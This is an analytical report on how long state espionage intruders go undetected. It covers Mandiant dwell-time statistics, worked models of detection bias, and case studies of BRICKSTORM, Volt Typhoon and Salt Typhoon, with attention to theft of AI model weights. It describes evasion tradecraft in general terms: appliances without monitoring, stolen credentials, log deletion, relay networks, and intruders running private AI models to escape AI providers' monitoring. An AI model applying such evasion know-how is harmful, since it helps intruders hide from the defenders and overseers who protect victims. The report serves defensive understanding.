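# Undetected state espionage: how long intruders stay, why victims miss them, and whether an AI developer would notice a theft

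## What happens in a long intrusion, and what counts as detecting it

State cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from other people's computers by an intelligence service or a group working for one. It starts with an intrusion, which is unauthorized access to an organization's computers or accounts, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, covers four suspected state campaigns in which the intruders spent years inside some of their victims' networks. The median stay across all the firm's espionage cases of 2025 was 122 days.

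There is often no yes-or-no answer to whether a victim knew about an intrusion. Someone may have seen an odd login and assumed a colleague was working late, so that the victim had the evidence for months before anybody understood it. The same difficulty applies to companies that train advanced AI models, so we need to define "notice" before asking whether one of them would notice a foreign intelligence service copying its work.

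### Why a spy stays quiet

The best-known kind of break-in uses ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. Unlike spies, these criminals eventually have to reveal themselves, because they must demand the ransom. According to the executive edition of the same review, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of the ransomware cases of 2025.

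Spies benefit from staying hidden because each extra day inside lets them read more mail, while a victim who finds out can change the passwords or the plans. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a post introducing the review, saw criminals and espionage groups diverging in 2025, with criminals seeking immediate impact and espionage groups seeking "extreme persistence". Herbert Lin, writing as chief scientist of the US National Research Council's computer science board, called such spying "cyberexploitation". He wrote that it is usually clandestine and that those who do it intervene as little as they can while still getting the information out.

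MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs intruders' aims and methods, lists "exfiltration" and "impact" as separate aims. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's network. Impact covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data. Encrypting files, as some criminals do, is a form of impact, and it stops the victim's machines from working. A spy can achieve their goal through exfiltration alone, which leaves the machines working normally.

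A spy who steals a file also usually leaves the original in place, because the theft only requires a copy. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry, repeats the definition of the US standards institute NIST, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The word "transfer" is slightly misleading, since the victim still has the information. The theft need not even involve touching a file. The US National Academies pointed out that someone can intercept and decrypt information without the owner realizing it. A victim therefore can't detect the theft by checking that everything is still in place. Any evidence will be in telemetry, the records (including logs) that machines and networks produce about their own activity.

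Model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, are vulnerable to the same kind of theft. A state that copied them would get the product of all the computing, data and research that went into the training (a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4). According to RAND (2024), a US research organization, it would then need only the hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, which it might infer from the weights. It could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

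### From first access to public disclosure

Mandiant's *Targeted attack life cycle* divides an intrusion into eight phases of attacker activity, from research on the target to "complete mission". Describing who knew what and when also requires stages for the victim.

First access is the moment the intruder gets in, usually by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. Many of these machines are edge devices, which sit at the border of a network, such as firewalls and the VPN (virtual private network) gateways that staff use to connect from home. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) joined US agencies in issuing a fact sheet about state intruders who use edge devices that their makers no longer support, both to get into networks and to stay there.

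Next the intruder needs a lasting foothold, because the flaw or stolen password first used to get in may stop working. The usual foothold is a backdoor, hidden software that lets an intruder return to a machine at will. Some intruders install several different backdoors, while others log in through the company's own VPN, as an employee would.

The first machine an intruder breaks into seldom holds the data they want. So the intruder collects passwords, works out where the valuable files are and logs in to other machines. Investigators call this spread from one machine to another lateral movement. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that using real passwords and tools already on the system may be stealthier than bringing in new software. The main defense on laptops and servers is endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches them and reports suspicious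 behavior, but edge devices usually cannot run it.

Exfiltration follows. It may happen once, or every week for a year.

Detection is the moment someone notices evidence that comes from the intrusion, whether or not they understand what it means. That person may be outside the victim's organization. In 34% of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of a possible break-in from an outsider, such as a police force or a security company. An analyst who sees the intruder's login and mistakes it for a colleague's has also detected the intrusion. Recognition comes when the victim understands that the evidence means an intrusion, which can happen minutes or months after detection, or never.

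Scoping means working out which systems the intruder reached and what the intruder took. It depends on old telemetry, but many organizations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. Mandiant compared that with the average dwell time of 393 days in its cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used by a suspected Chinese espionage group. With 90-day retention, the logs of the break-in would have been gone for about ten months when the investigation of an average case began. Logs that survive may also lack the necessary detail. One client's logs showed all the traffic from part of its network to the cloud under a single address, so the investigators could not tell which machines the intruder controlled. A victim that cannot determine what was stolen may have to assume that the intruder took everything within reach.

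Eviction means removing every backdoor and canceling every stolen password, preferably all at once, since an intruder who loses one entrance can switch to another. It is hard to be confident that an eviction worked without knowing how the intruder got in. Eviction also may not last. Aldridge (2012), an investigator at the same firm, told a security conference that such attackers will return, and that defenders should count it as winning if they make the attackers' work harder and find them faster the next time.

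Public disclosure, if it happens, usually comes last. Real cases do not always follow this order. The intruder may keep copying data after being detected, and a nervous victim may start evicting the intruder before it has worked out how far the intrusion extends.

### One intrusion, several answers

Take an invented company that designs ship engines.

| Date | What happens | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
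| March 3, 2024 | An intruder gets into the VPN gateway through a flaw in its software | First access |
| March 5, 2024 | The intruder installs a backdoor on the gateway | Foothold |
| April 20, 2024 | The intruder logs in to the design server with an administrator's password | Movement |
| May 2, 2024 | The first engine designs leave the network | Exfiltration |
| September 16, 2024 | EDR on the server raises an alert about a login at 3 a.m.; an analyst assumes the administrator was working late and closes it | Detection |
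| February 14, 2025 | After a call from a government agency, the security team reopens the alert and understands it | Recognition |
| April 30, 2025 | Investigators finish their list of machines and files | Scoping |
| May 10, 2025 | The company replaces the gateway and every password in one weekend | Eviction |
| September 3, 2025 | The company tells its customers and the press | Public disclosure |

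Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first access and the first detection of the intrusion, which here is 197 days. But the company did not know it had an intruder until day 348, and the 151-day delay was entirely due to one analyst's reasonable-sounding mistake. Someone who cares about the engine designs might prefer to count from the first copying to recognition, which gives 288 days during which a foreign navy could study them while the company suspected nothing. A customer who read the announcement in September 2025 could fairly say that the intrusion stayed hidden for 549 days. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure the time between different pairs of stages, and a headline with one number rarely specifies the pair.

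The companies that publish such figures don't settle the matter. Mandiant counts the days an attacker is present before detection. It says internal detection happens when an organization "independently discovers it has been compromised", which suggests recognition, but its first example is an alert from a security appliance. The engine company had an alert on day 197, so an investigator could defend either figure. No authority decides between them. NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from the institute's own publications, and it comes with a caution against treating most of its entries as "official" or "preferred".

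The engine company would probably never learn of the events at the top of that table. If it keeps logs for 90 days, then on February 14, 2025, they go back only to November 16, 2024, long after the break-in and the first copying. The September alert may survive, because organizations often keep EDR alerts for 180 days or more (the detailed telemetry behind them typically lasts 7 to 30 days, according to Mandiant). The company could then be confident only that the intruder was inside by September 16, and it would honestly report an intrusion of "at least 151 days" when the true length was 348. The date on the backdoor's file might point further back, if the intruder had not altered it. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that falsified file dates and removed its own entries from login records.

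The invented intruder also waited two months after first gaining access before copying anything. An intruder can move much faster. Mandiant (2024) reported that its red teams, the testers whom clients hire to play the attacker, take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. A victim that detects an intruder in two weeks has done well by the standards of espionage cases but may still have lost what it most wanted to protect.

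### What the victim knew

A customer of the engine company who searched the news on June 1, 2024, December 1, 2024, March 1, 2025 or June 1, 2025 would have found no report of an intrusion. What the company knew was different on each date. In June 2024 it had seen nothing. By December it had seen something and misread it. By March it had found part of the intrusion, and by June 2025 it knew and stayed silent. People tend to call all four situations "undetected", and an outsider could not tell them apart or distinguish them from a company that nobody had broken into.

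Some victims detect nothing, perhaps because the intruder kept to machines without EDR or used real passwords so well that no record looked odd. Most of the organizations that installed the tampered SolarWinds software in 2020 detected nothing for months. Better telemetry or a warning from an outsider may help in these cases.

A victim who sees signs of an intrusion but misreads them has detected the intrusion without recognizing it. The engine company's analyst had the right alert on the screen but explained it wrongly, so more sensors would not have helped. Innocent explanations are usually right, since most logins at odd hours are somebody working late, and this makes it hard for victims to correct the mistake on their own. Such mistakes are also hard to study, because researchers can count only the ones that someone later corrected.

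Finding part of an intrusion reduces the pressure to keep looking, because the security team has a success to point to. In March 2025 the engine company's investigators knew about the server but had not yet got to the gateway. If they had stopped there and changed the passwords, the intruder would have come back through the backdoor that same week, while the company believed the matter was closed. A record of a detection and an eviction therefore doesn't prove that no intruder remains. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, found one intruder and missed another.

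A company that knows about an intrusion and stays silent has still detected it. The engine maker kept quiet for 201 days after it recognized the intrusion. It could have had good reasons, since an announcement before May 10 would have warned the intruder that eviction was coming. It could also have had less defensible ones. Mandiant notes that a victim that has to go public without being able to give the extent of the theft may lose customers' trust and face scrutiny under breach disclosure laws. Judging victims' ability to detect intrusions by their announcements will therefore underestimate it, because some of the victims who said nothing had noticed.

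## Dwell time: how it is measured and what the figures leave out

Public announcements leave out the victims who kept quiet, but the investigators those victims hired still saw the evidence. Mandiant pools its investigations every year, removes the clients' names and publishes the dwell times. The median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. (The median is the middle case: half of the intrusions were shorter and half were longer.)

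The median for espionage cases is far higher, at 122 days. Cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and earn money for the regime, had the same median, and several went undetected for more than a year.

Reported dwell time has fallen from 416 days at the start of the series to 14 days in the latest figure. Defenders may well catch the typical intruder far faster than they used to, but the series is much weaker evidence about spies, partly because most of its cases aren't espionage and partly because it can only include intrusions that somebody found.

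### The series since 2011

Mandiant also records how each victim learned of the intrusion. In 2025, victims detected it through their own staff or security tools in 52% of cases. An outside organization told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom note. Mandiant's long-term series combines outside organizations and attackers, so "someone else" in this table covers both.

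| Year of investigation | Median, all cases (days) | Median when the victim noticed first | Median when someone else told the victim | Share of cases in which someone else told the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 69% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 53% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 47% |
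| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 38% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 41% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 53% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 41% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 47% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 48% |

Median dwell time has fallen greatly and almost without interruption. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) described the rise from 10 to 11 days as the first since the yearly reviews began in 2010, but the median had also risen from 99 to 101 days in 2017.

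The last column has no such trend after 2012. Victims noticed the intruder themselves in 62% of cases in 2017, when the overall median stay was 101 days, but in only 37% of cases in 2022, when it was 16 days. So the median fell because stays got shorter in both groups, not because more victims were finding their own intruders.

The median for victims told by an outside organization was 26 days in both 2024 and 2025, even though the table's median for all victims who heard from someone else appears to have more than doubled, from 11 to 25 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) repeated the table's comparison. The separate 2024 medians are in Kutscher (2025), *M-Trends 2025*, the post that introduced the previous year's review. When the attackers themselves told the victim, the median was 5 days in 2024 and 7 days in 2025.

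The combined figure of 11 days makes sense as a blend of 26 and 5. The 25 is harder to explain as a blend of 26 and 7, because attackers sent more than a quarter of the notices in 2025, which should have pulled the combined figure well below 25. The firm may have grouped cases differently in the two years, or an unusual number of cases may have fallen around day 25. Either way, the increase is not good evidence that outside warnings suddenly got slower.

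### Are defenders getting faster?

Reed (2023) wrote in an article for IBM that "we're winning the global battle over dwell time", when median dwell time had just reached 16 days. The median fell to 10 days the following year, and Kutscher (2024), in *M-Trends 2024*, called this "a big win for defenders" while acknowledging that other factors, such as ransomware, also help lower the figure.

Decent evidence supports the optimistic view. Among victims who noticed the intruder themselves, rather than learning of it from a ransom note, the median dwell time fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 days in 2025. The share of intrusions Mandiant investigated that had lasted more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

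The median dwell time over all cases can fall a long way even if no one gets better at detecting intruders. Suppose that spies stay between 100 and 700 days, spread evenly, and that criminals stay between 1 and 21 days. An investigator who handles 80 spies and 20 criminals in a year will report a median of about 325 days. If the next year's hundred cases are 40 spies and 60 criminals, the median will be about 18 days. Spies stayed just as long in the second year as in the first, so the drop, which is about as large as the real one since 2011, came entirely from the change in the mix of cases.

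Ransomware cases are too few to explain why the 2025 median is so low, although they tend to be short because the attackers reveal themselves. They made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations that year. Mandiant put their median stay at nine days, and at five days when the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Of the cases without ransomware, 40.5% ended within a week and another 18.7% within 30 days, so their median lies between 8 and 30 days. Interpolating gives about 16 days, which means that removing every ransomware case would raise the overall median by only a couple of days.

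Other criminals are fast too. Extortion of all kinds accounted for 23% of intrusions in 2025, and some gangs skip the encryption and threaten to publish what they stole. Attackers announced themselves in 14% of all cases. Ransomware accounted for less than half of these, or about 6% of all cases (44% of 13%). Most of the rest presumably involved gangs holding stolen data.

The overall median dwell time fell from 24 days to 10 between 2020 and 2023. A growing proportion of criminals does not easily explain the fall, because the share of Mandiant's cases in which it saw attackers making money stayed between 26% and 38% in every year from 2020 to 2025. Better detection is a reasonable guess. The criminals may also have sped up, since a gang that sends its demand on day 5 rather than day 25 cuts its own dwell time by 20 days even if the victim gets no better at detection.

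The mix of cases seems to explain the latest rise. Mandiant attributed the longer stays of 2025 to the number of cases in which intruders, including spies and North Korean IT workers, wanted lasting access. Espionage groups were 16% of the intruder groups its investigators encountered, up from 8% the year before. In its announcement, the firm gave a different explanation, "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". That would mean intruders of a given type had become harder to catch, but a change in the mix is enough to explain a rise even if they had not.

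Mandiant gives its 2025 workload in hours (over 500,000) rather than intrusions, but the percentages in its dwell-time chart match a set of 412 intrusions, 54 of them ransomware, to the last decimal. A multiple of 412 would also match. If the total was 412, replacing only about 15 short intrusions with long ones would raise the median from 11 to 14 days. In that case, about 25 of the year's intrusions would have lasted more than a year, and one would have lasted at least five years.

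If more espionage cases pushed the median up in 2025, fewer of them, relative to crime, could have pushed it down in earlier years. Separating that effect from faster detection would take a yearly series for espionage cases alone, investigated by the same firm with the same methods. Without one, the overall series doesn't seem able to show whether victims got faster at noticing spies, though they probably did get faster at noticing ordinary intruders.

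The 122-day figure avoids the problem of the mix, but it may exaggerate how long the typical spy lasts. Investigators have to infer an intruder's motive from what the intruder did, and Mandiant listed the goal as unknown for 37% of the groups it encountered in 2025. If a victim throws a spy out on the second day, the spy may not have done anything yet that looks like spying, and the case would then count toward the 14-day median but not the 122-day one.

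### Averages, and first days that nobody can date

The 122-day figure is a median, while the 393 days for the BRICKSTORM cases is a mean, and for dwell times the two can be far apart. For example, five invented intrusions of 20, 60, 122, 300 and 1,500 days have a median of 122 days and a mean of about 400. Since a single set of cases could produce roughly both published numbers, the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the BRICKSTORM group hid better than other spies.

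The median is the better guide to a typical case, and one extreme intrusion can't distort it. But it also doesn't reflect how long the worst cases last. If the 1,500-day intrusion had lasted 5,000 days, the median would still be 122 days. For espionage the worst cases may matter most, since the harm grows with the amount of mail or research that the intruder can read. Calculating the total number of days that spies spent inside requires the mean, multiplied by the number of cases.

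Both statistics depend on knowing the day of first access, but investigators count from the earliest evidence they can find. Mandiant, for example, describes its longest cases as ones that victims discovered more than six months after "the first evidence of malicious activity". This is why the invented engine company's dwell time was reported as "at least 151" days when it was actually 348.

This error consistently makes the published figures too low, and it affects espionage more than crime. Records from last week usually survive, so investigators can date a short intrusion correctly, but records of the start of a long intrusion are more likely to be lost. An investigator who counts a long case from its earliest surviving trace will record too few days, and one who drops it because it can't be dated removes a long case from the data.

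Stolen passwords make it harder to tell when an intrusion began, because the first malicious login looks just like the employee's own. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, a summary of four firms' yearly reports for the training organization SANS, thinks the true share of ransomware cases that began with a stolen password is far higher than the 10% in Mandiant's data. Investigators often see only a remote connection and no sign of password guessing, which suggests but doesn't prove that the intruder already had the password.

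### The intrusions that nobody found

These statistics include an intrusion only if somebody found it and the victim then hired the firm that keeps the statistics. The second condition creates a familiar bias. Chapman points out that each firm draws on its own clients, whose experience may not match that of any particular organization or industry. Mandiant's median leaves out a government agency that investigates its own break-ins in secret, and a small company that wipes an infected server and moves on.

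An intrusion that nobody has found has no measured dwell time, so it is missing from the data entirely, even if it has lasted for years.

Suppose that 1,000 intrusions begin on the same day, and that each one has a 0.1% chance of detection on every day that follows. The share still hidden after *n* days is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.999^*n*. Half of them are still hidden when 0.999^*n* = 0.5, which gives

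*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 days.

So the true median dwell time is about 693 days. Now suppose that a researcher collects every detected case after one year. The share still hidden is 0.999^365, or about 69%, so victims have found 31% of the intrusions, roughly 306 of them. Half of those 306 came to light by the day on which 15.3% of the original thousand had been found:

*n* = ln(1 − 0.153) / ln 0.999 ≈ 166 days.

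The researcher reports a median of 166 days, less than a quarter of the true figure. Every case in the data is real and correctly dated, so the error comes entirely from the 694 missing intrusions. With a longer wait, the reported median would slowly approach the true figure, reaching about 300 days after two years, 544 after five and 667 after ten.

The reported number is also a poor measure of how good the defenders are. Here is the same calculation with a daily chance of detection a tenth as high, and with one twice as high.

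| Daily chance of detection | Found after one year | Reported median after one year | True median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 4% | 181 days | 6,931 days (19 years) |
| 0.1% | 31% | 166 days | 693 days |
| 0.2% | 52% | 150 days | 346 days |

Defenders in the last row are twenty times as likely to catch an intruder on any given day as those in the first row, but the reported median dwell time differs by only a month. Even with very poor defenders, the median can't rise much above 182 days, because the intrusions they do find in the 365-day window are spread almost evenly across it. In this setup, the median mostly reflects the length of the study.

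### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

The example assumes that all the intrusions start at the same time, that the daily chance of detection never changes and is the same for every intruder, that no intruder leaves voluntarily, and that investigators can date every first access. None of this is true of real intrusions, and the first assumption greatly affects how much of the example applies to Mandiant's data.

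Mandiant counts the cases it investigated during a calendar year, whenever they started, rather than following a group of intrusions that began on one day. If the same number of intrusions had begun every day for decades, those detected in 2025 would include some that began in 2024, some from 2020 and a few from 2010, in the right proportions, and the median would be the correct 693 days. So it would be wrong to apply the example's factor of four to the 122-day figure.

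The bias returns if intrusions are becoming more common, because more of the cases found each year are then recent ones, which must have been short. If the number of new intrusions doubled every two years, with the same 0.1% daily chance of detection, the median dwell time of cases found in a given year would be about 355 days instead of 693. The bias also returns with any new method of hiding. If a spy agency starts using a new kind of backdoor in 2024, nobody can find a five-year case of it in 2025, however well it works.

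Known cases are also a poor sample of the undetected ones, because victims tend to find careless intruders first. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 intruders are careless, with a 1% chance of detection per day, and the other 500 are careful, with a 0.01% chance. After a year, victims have found 487 of the careless intruders and 18 of the careful ones, and the reported median is only 69 days. But 495 intruders are still inside, including 482 careful ones, half of whom will remain undetected for another 19 years or more.

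Finally, some intrusions may never be detected. Suppose that 400 of the original 1,000 can never be found, perhaps because they sit on machines that nobody examines, and the other 600 keep the 0.1% daily chance of detection. After one year, victims have found about 184 cases rather than 306, but the median dwell time of those cases is still 166 days. The true median for all 1,000 rises to about 1,791 days. If more than half could never be found, there would be no true median, because detections would never reach half the total. Published dwell times would look the same in all these scenarios. The number of detected cases would differ, but that helps only someone who already knows how many intrusions there were.

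A steady stream of cases fixes the first problem but not this last one. If the same number of intrusions started every day for decades, the median dwell time of the detected cases would settle at 693 days whether 400 in every thousand stayed hidden forever or none did.

### Spies who are still inside

Dwell-time figures show that long stays are not especially rare. Half of the spies whom Mandiant's clients knew about by the end of an investigation had gone unnoticed for four months or more. Some of them had stayed longer than measured, because the first days of their intrusions are missing from the record. However, the figure also excludes spies who left too early for anyone to identify them as spies, which makes the typical stay look longer than it was.

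The 122-day figure does not mean that a spy has probably been caught by then. In the example with a constant 0.1% daily chance of detection, an intruder who has already lasted a year has a median of 693 days left, the same as one who arrived today. If intruders differ in skill, one who has lasted a year is likely to be among the more careful ones and can expect to stay even longer.

How much an organization can conclude from a year of finding no spy depends on how likely it was to detect one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar organizations have a spy inside. (The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real share.) With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, 31 of the 100 find their spy during the year and 69 do not. Those 69 are about 7% of the 969 organizations that found nothing, so a year without a detection lowers the probability of having a spy only from 10% to about 7%. With a 1% daily chance,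 97 of the 100 find their spy, and the probability for an organization that found nothing drops to about 0.3%. If any spy would be on a machine that nobody checks, finding nothing is no evidence and the probability stays at 10%.

A year without a detected intrusion is evidence that none occurred, but the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on the daily chance of detection. Published dwell times can't be used to work out that chance, because very different chances can produce nearly the same median. An organization has to estimate it by looking at which of its machines produce telemetry, who reads it, and what a careful intruder could do without leaving a record.

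## Why a state intruder can stay for months without being seen

An intruder can keep the daily chance of detection low by working on machines that nobody watches and, everywhere else, by doing only what a legitimate user might do. The intruders who used BRICKSTORM, the backdoor with the 393-day average stay, did both. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) described the cases that Mandiant had handled since March 2025 and attributed them to a suspected Chinese group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups.

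The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, outsourcing companies and firms that host software for other businesses. Many of them were useful as routes to other targets. A software host holds its customers' data and may have access to their networks, and a technology company's source code can help a spy find flaws for the next break-in. The group seems to have targeted the law firms for their work on national security and international trade. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), an analysis by US and Canadian agencies, reports mainly government and information technology targets, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The two lists probably differ because Mandiant sees its clients' networks, while the agencies see more of the government's.

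### Machines that nobody watches

The intruders put BRICKSTORM on network appliances, which are closed computers built for a single job. These appliances, including edge devices such as firewalls, usually can't run EDR. Yoder and colleagues add that appliances are often missing from the victim's list of equipment, and that their logs often never reach the central system where analysts look for trouble. A company can have excellent security on 5,000 laptops and still miss an intruder who stays on the firewall.

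The group also consistently targeted virtualization servers, which each run many simulated computers, or virtual machines. A company may keep its passwords, mail and design files on virtual machines that share the same hardware, and whoever controls the management software can copy any of them whole. In at least two cases the intruders copied servers that stored passwords or controlled logins, and could then read the files from the copy. The original servers probably had security software, but such software works only while the computer is running, and the intruders never switched the copies on. In one published example, the intruders deleted the copy 28 minutes after giving the order to make it.

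An intruder might stay hidden for far longer than 393 days on a machine that sends no telemetry. The Hacker News' *Daxin Resurfaces in Taiwan Alongside Stupig Pre-Login SYSTEM Backdoor* (2026) describes a computer at a Taiwanese manufacturer that sent none until May 12, 2026. By July, researchers at the security company Symantec had reported two backdoors on it, both with build dates from early 2013, and they suspect that the intrusion went unnoticed for 13 years. The build dates are weak evidence for that length, because an intruder could have installed old programs much later. The discovery of the backdoors within about two months of the first telemetry is stronger evidence that the lack of telemetry had helped hide the intruder.

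### An intruder who looks like an employee

An intruder who wants mail or source code usually has to leave the unwatched machines eventually. If the intruder logs in with a valid password, each visit produces much the same record as an employee's. Intruders using BRICKSTORM moved to the virtualization servers with valid passwords, which their malware on the appliances had probably captured. In several cases they also logged in to the victim's internal code store and downloaded projects, as a programmer would.

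Intruders can also connect from addresses that look normal for an employee, so an analyst may not see a login from the wrong country. The security firm Volexity investigated a group it calls VerdantBamboo, which overlaps with the China-linked group UNC5221. The group reached a storage appliance from addresses that the victim's own VPN had assigned, so it looked like somebody working from home (The Hacker News, 2026). Another China-linked group, UNC6508, used real passwords to enter an administrator's account from addresses inside the United States, according to VPNCentral's *PRC-Nexus UNC6508 Hackers Backdoored REDCap Servers*. CyberScoop reported that UNC6508 broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and stayed active there until it was discovered in November 2025, about 26 months later.

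A second login step, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful. But CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA*, which covers another group that overlaps with UNC5221, describes a case in which the intruder logged in and then registered its own device for the codes. The group also downloaded files about one victim's incident response team, which was responsible for finding intruders.

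Intruders can also avoid bringing in suspicious software by using the administrators' own tools, which security companies call "living off the land". Copying a virtual machine, for example, is ordinary maintenance. To read mail, the intruders who used BRICKSTORM used a Microsoft feature that lets an approved application open any mailbox in the organization. The logs of such actions may be complete and accurate, but to recognize a theft, an analyst has to know that no administrator meant to copy a particular server on a particular night.

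Velvet Ant, another China-linked group, altered the programs that check passwords. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* (2026) reports that the firm Sygnia found the group had spent nearly a decade inside one organization. The altered programs accepted a secret password, and some versions also recorded users' passwords. They otherwise worked normally, so employees could log in as usual.

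### Records that disappear

Intruders also remove evidence. The group using the BRICKSTORM backdoor created an account to install it on one server, then deleted the account less than 13 minutes later. In several cases the group also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only because it was still in old backups. The group did not reuse its malware or control domains from one victim to the next, so traces from one case were little help in finding others.

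The deletions were not always thorough. The server's audit log recorded both the creation and the removal of that short-lived account. An intruder who controls a machine can often edit the logs stored on it, but would have to break into a second system to change copies already sent there.

Other records simply expire. On day 393 of an intrusion, a log that the victim keeps for 90 days reaches back to day 304. The first 303 days are missing, which is 77% of the stay and includes the break-in. Yoder and colleagues name this as a reason why they often couldn't establish how the intruders got in. The same arithmetic for other stays and other retention periods gives:

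| Logs kept for | Days missing from a 122-day stay (the espionage median) | Days missing from a 393-day stay | Days missing from a ten-year stay | Storage compared with 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 32 | 303 | 3,560 | 1× |
| 180 days | 0 | 213 | 3,470 | 2× |
| 1 year | 0 | 28 | 3,285 | 4.1× |
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 2,920 | 8.1× |

Longer retention reveals the way in only if it covers the entire stay. For a 393-day intrusion, going from 90 days to 180 recovers another 90 days of evidence about what the intruder did, but none about the break-in. Even a full year of logs would miss the first 28 days. (Since 393 is a mean, a year could still cover most of the individual cases.)

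The table also assumes that the victim saves the logs on the day of detection. If the victim recognizes the intrusion only 60 days later, a 90-day log goes back only to day 364, and nearly all the evidence from before detection is gone.

### Spying and preparing for sabotage

Some state intruders break in during peacetime so that they can disrupt the victim's systems in a later crisis, rather than mainly to steal secrets. Security agencies call this pre-positioning. The usual example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies accuse of preparing to sabotage infrastructure. Its longest stays are usually said to have lasted at least five years, a figure attributed to those agencies. A stay that long is plausible because a pre-positioned intruder only needs to check now and then that the backdoor still works. This creates fewer chances of detection than stealing secrets, which requires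 the intruder to keep finding new material and copying it out.

Volt Typhoon also hides where it connects from. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the network company Lumen, which found that the group used a covert and constantly changing relay network for its most sensitive intrusions. Relays pass the traffic through intermediate machines, so the victim sees a connection from an address with no obvious link to China, and blocking that address achieves little once the group has moved to another. Lumen's findings came out in October 2026, so years of publicity have evidently not stopped the group. Each earlier victim would have to search its own network to find out whether it had removed the group.

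Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group, is better known for collecting secrets, especially from telephone companies. Telephone networks depend on routers and switches, which are also appliances and carry other people's conversations. Mandiant, without naming Salt Typhoon, describes intruders who work almost entirely from such devices and use their built-in functions to copy the traffic passing through. ITPro's *Cloudflare warns state-backed hackers are ‘weaponizing legitimate enterprise ecosystems’* reports that Salt Typhoon relied heavily on living off the land for two years, notably against US state National Guard networks and congressional email.

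A victim often can't tell from a backdoor whether it is meant for spying or disruption. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, thinks China has shifted from bulk data theft toward long-term access that suits both. The purpose matters most when investigators find no sign of stolen data. That would be fairly good news for a victim of spying, provided the logs were good enough to reveal a theft, but a water company whose intruder was waiting to disrupt service would learn almost nothing from it about the danger.

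### AI as a way to hide

There is still little evidence that state intruders use AI to avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running, which could defeat security software that looks for known code. A later example, HONESTCUE, gets part of its code from Google's Gemini model. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, it then runs further malware in memory, leaving no files on the disk that would reveal it to investigators. But Google had not linked HONESTCUE to any campaign. Google's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, still described the benefits to attackers mainly as productivity gains, for example in researching targets and writing malware.

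A clearer case of hiding came in September 2026. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reported that Google had found China-linked intruders installing AI models on cloud networks they had broken into. One of them was UNC6508, the group in the medical research university case, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A spy who uses a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it, and Google has disabled accounts and other assets of groups it caught misusing Gemini. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026) pointed out that a privately run model avoids some of this outside monitoring.

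This hides the intruder from AI companies, but the victim may be more likely to notice. Running a capable model takes a lot of computing power, which could show up on the victim's cloud bill. In April 2026 Mandiant spotted an attacker renting high-performance processors at a victim's expense.

AI may help spies more by increasing the supply of stolen passwords. In the second quarter of 2026, criminals used AI agents to plan, build and run a theft campaign in under six hours. Their dashboard held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud services. The criminals built the campaign for speed, but a patient spy could use the same methods to get more ways to pass as a legitimate user.

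Mandiant attributes the vast majority of breaches in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures, and does not think that year's breaches were the direct result of AI. Yoder and colleagues explain the 393-day stays without mentioning AI. AI may soon play a larger part, since Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving beyond simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents.

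### What defenders can fix, and what it costs

Security firms understand these causes well, and fairly ordinary measures reduce all of them. Paganini (2026), in *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, thought that UNC6508's long stay reflected the defenders' poor visibility more than the group's skill. Poor visibility may also explain long stays on many appliances. A firewall's management address has little reason to contact the internet except to download updates and send crash reports to its maker, so if somebody monitors its traffic, anything unexpected should stand out much more than it would from a laptop.

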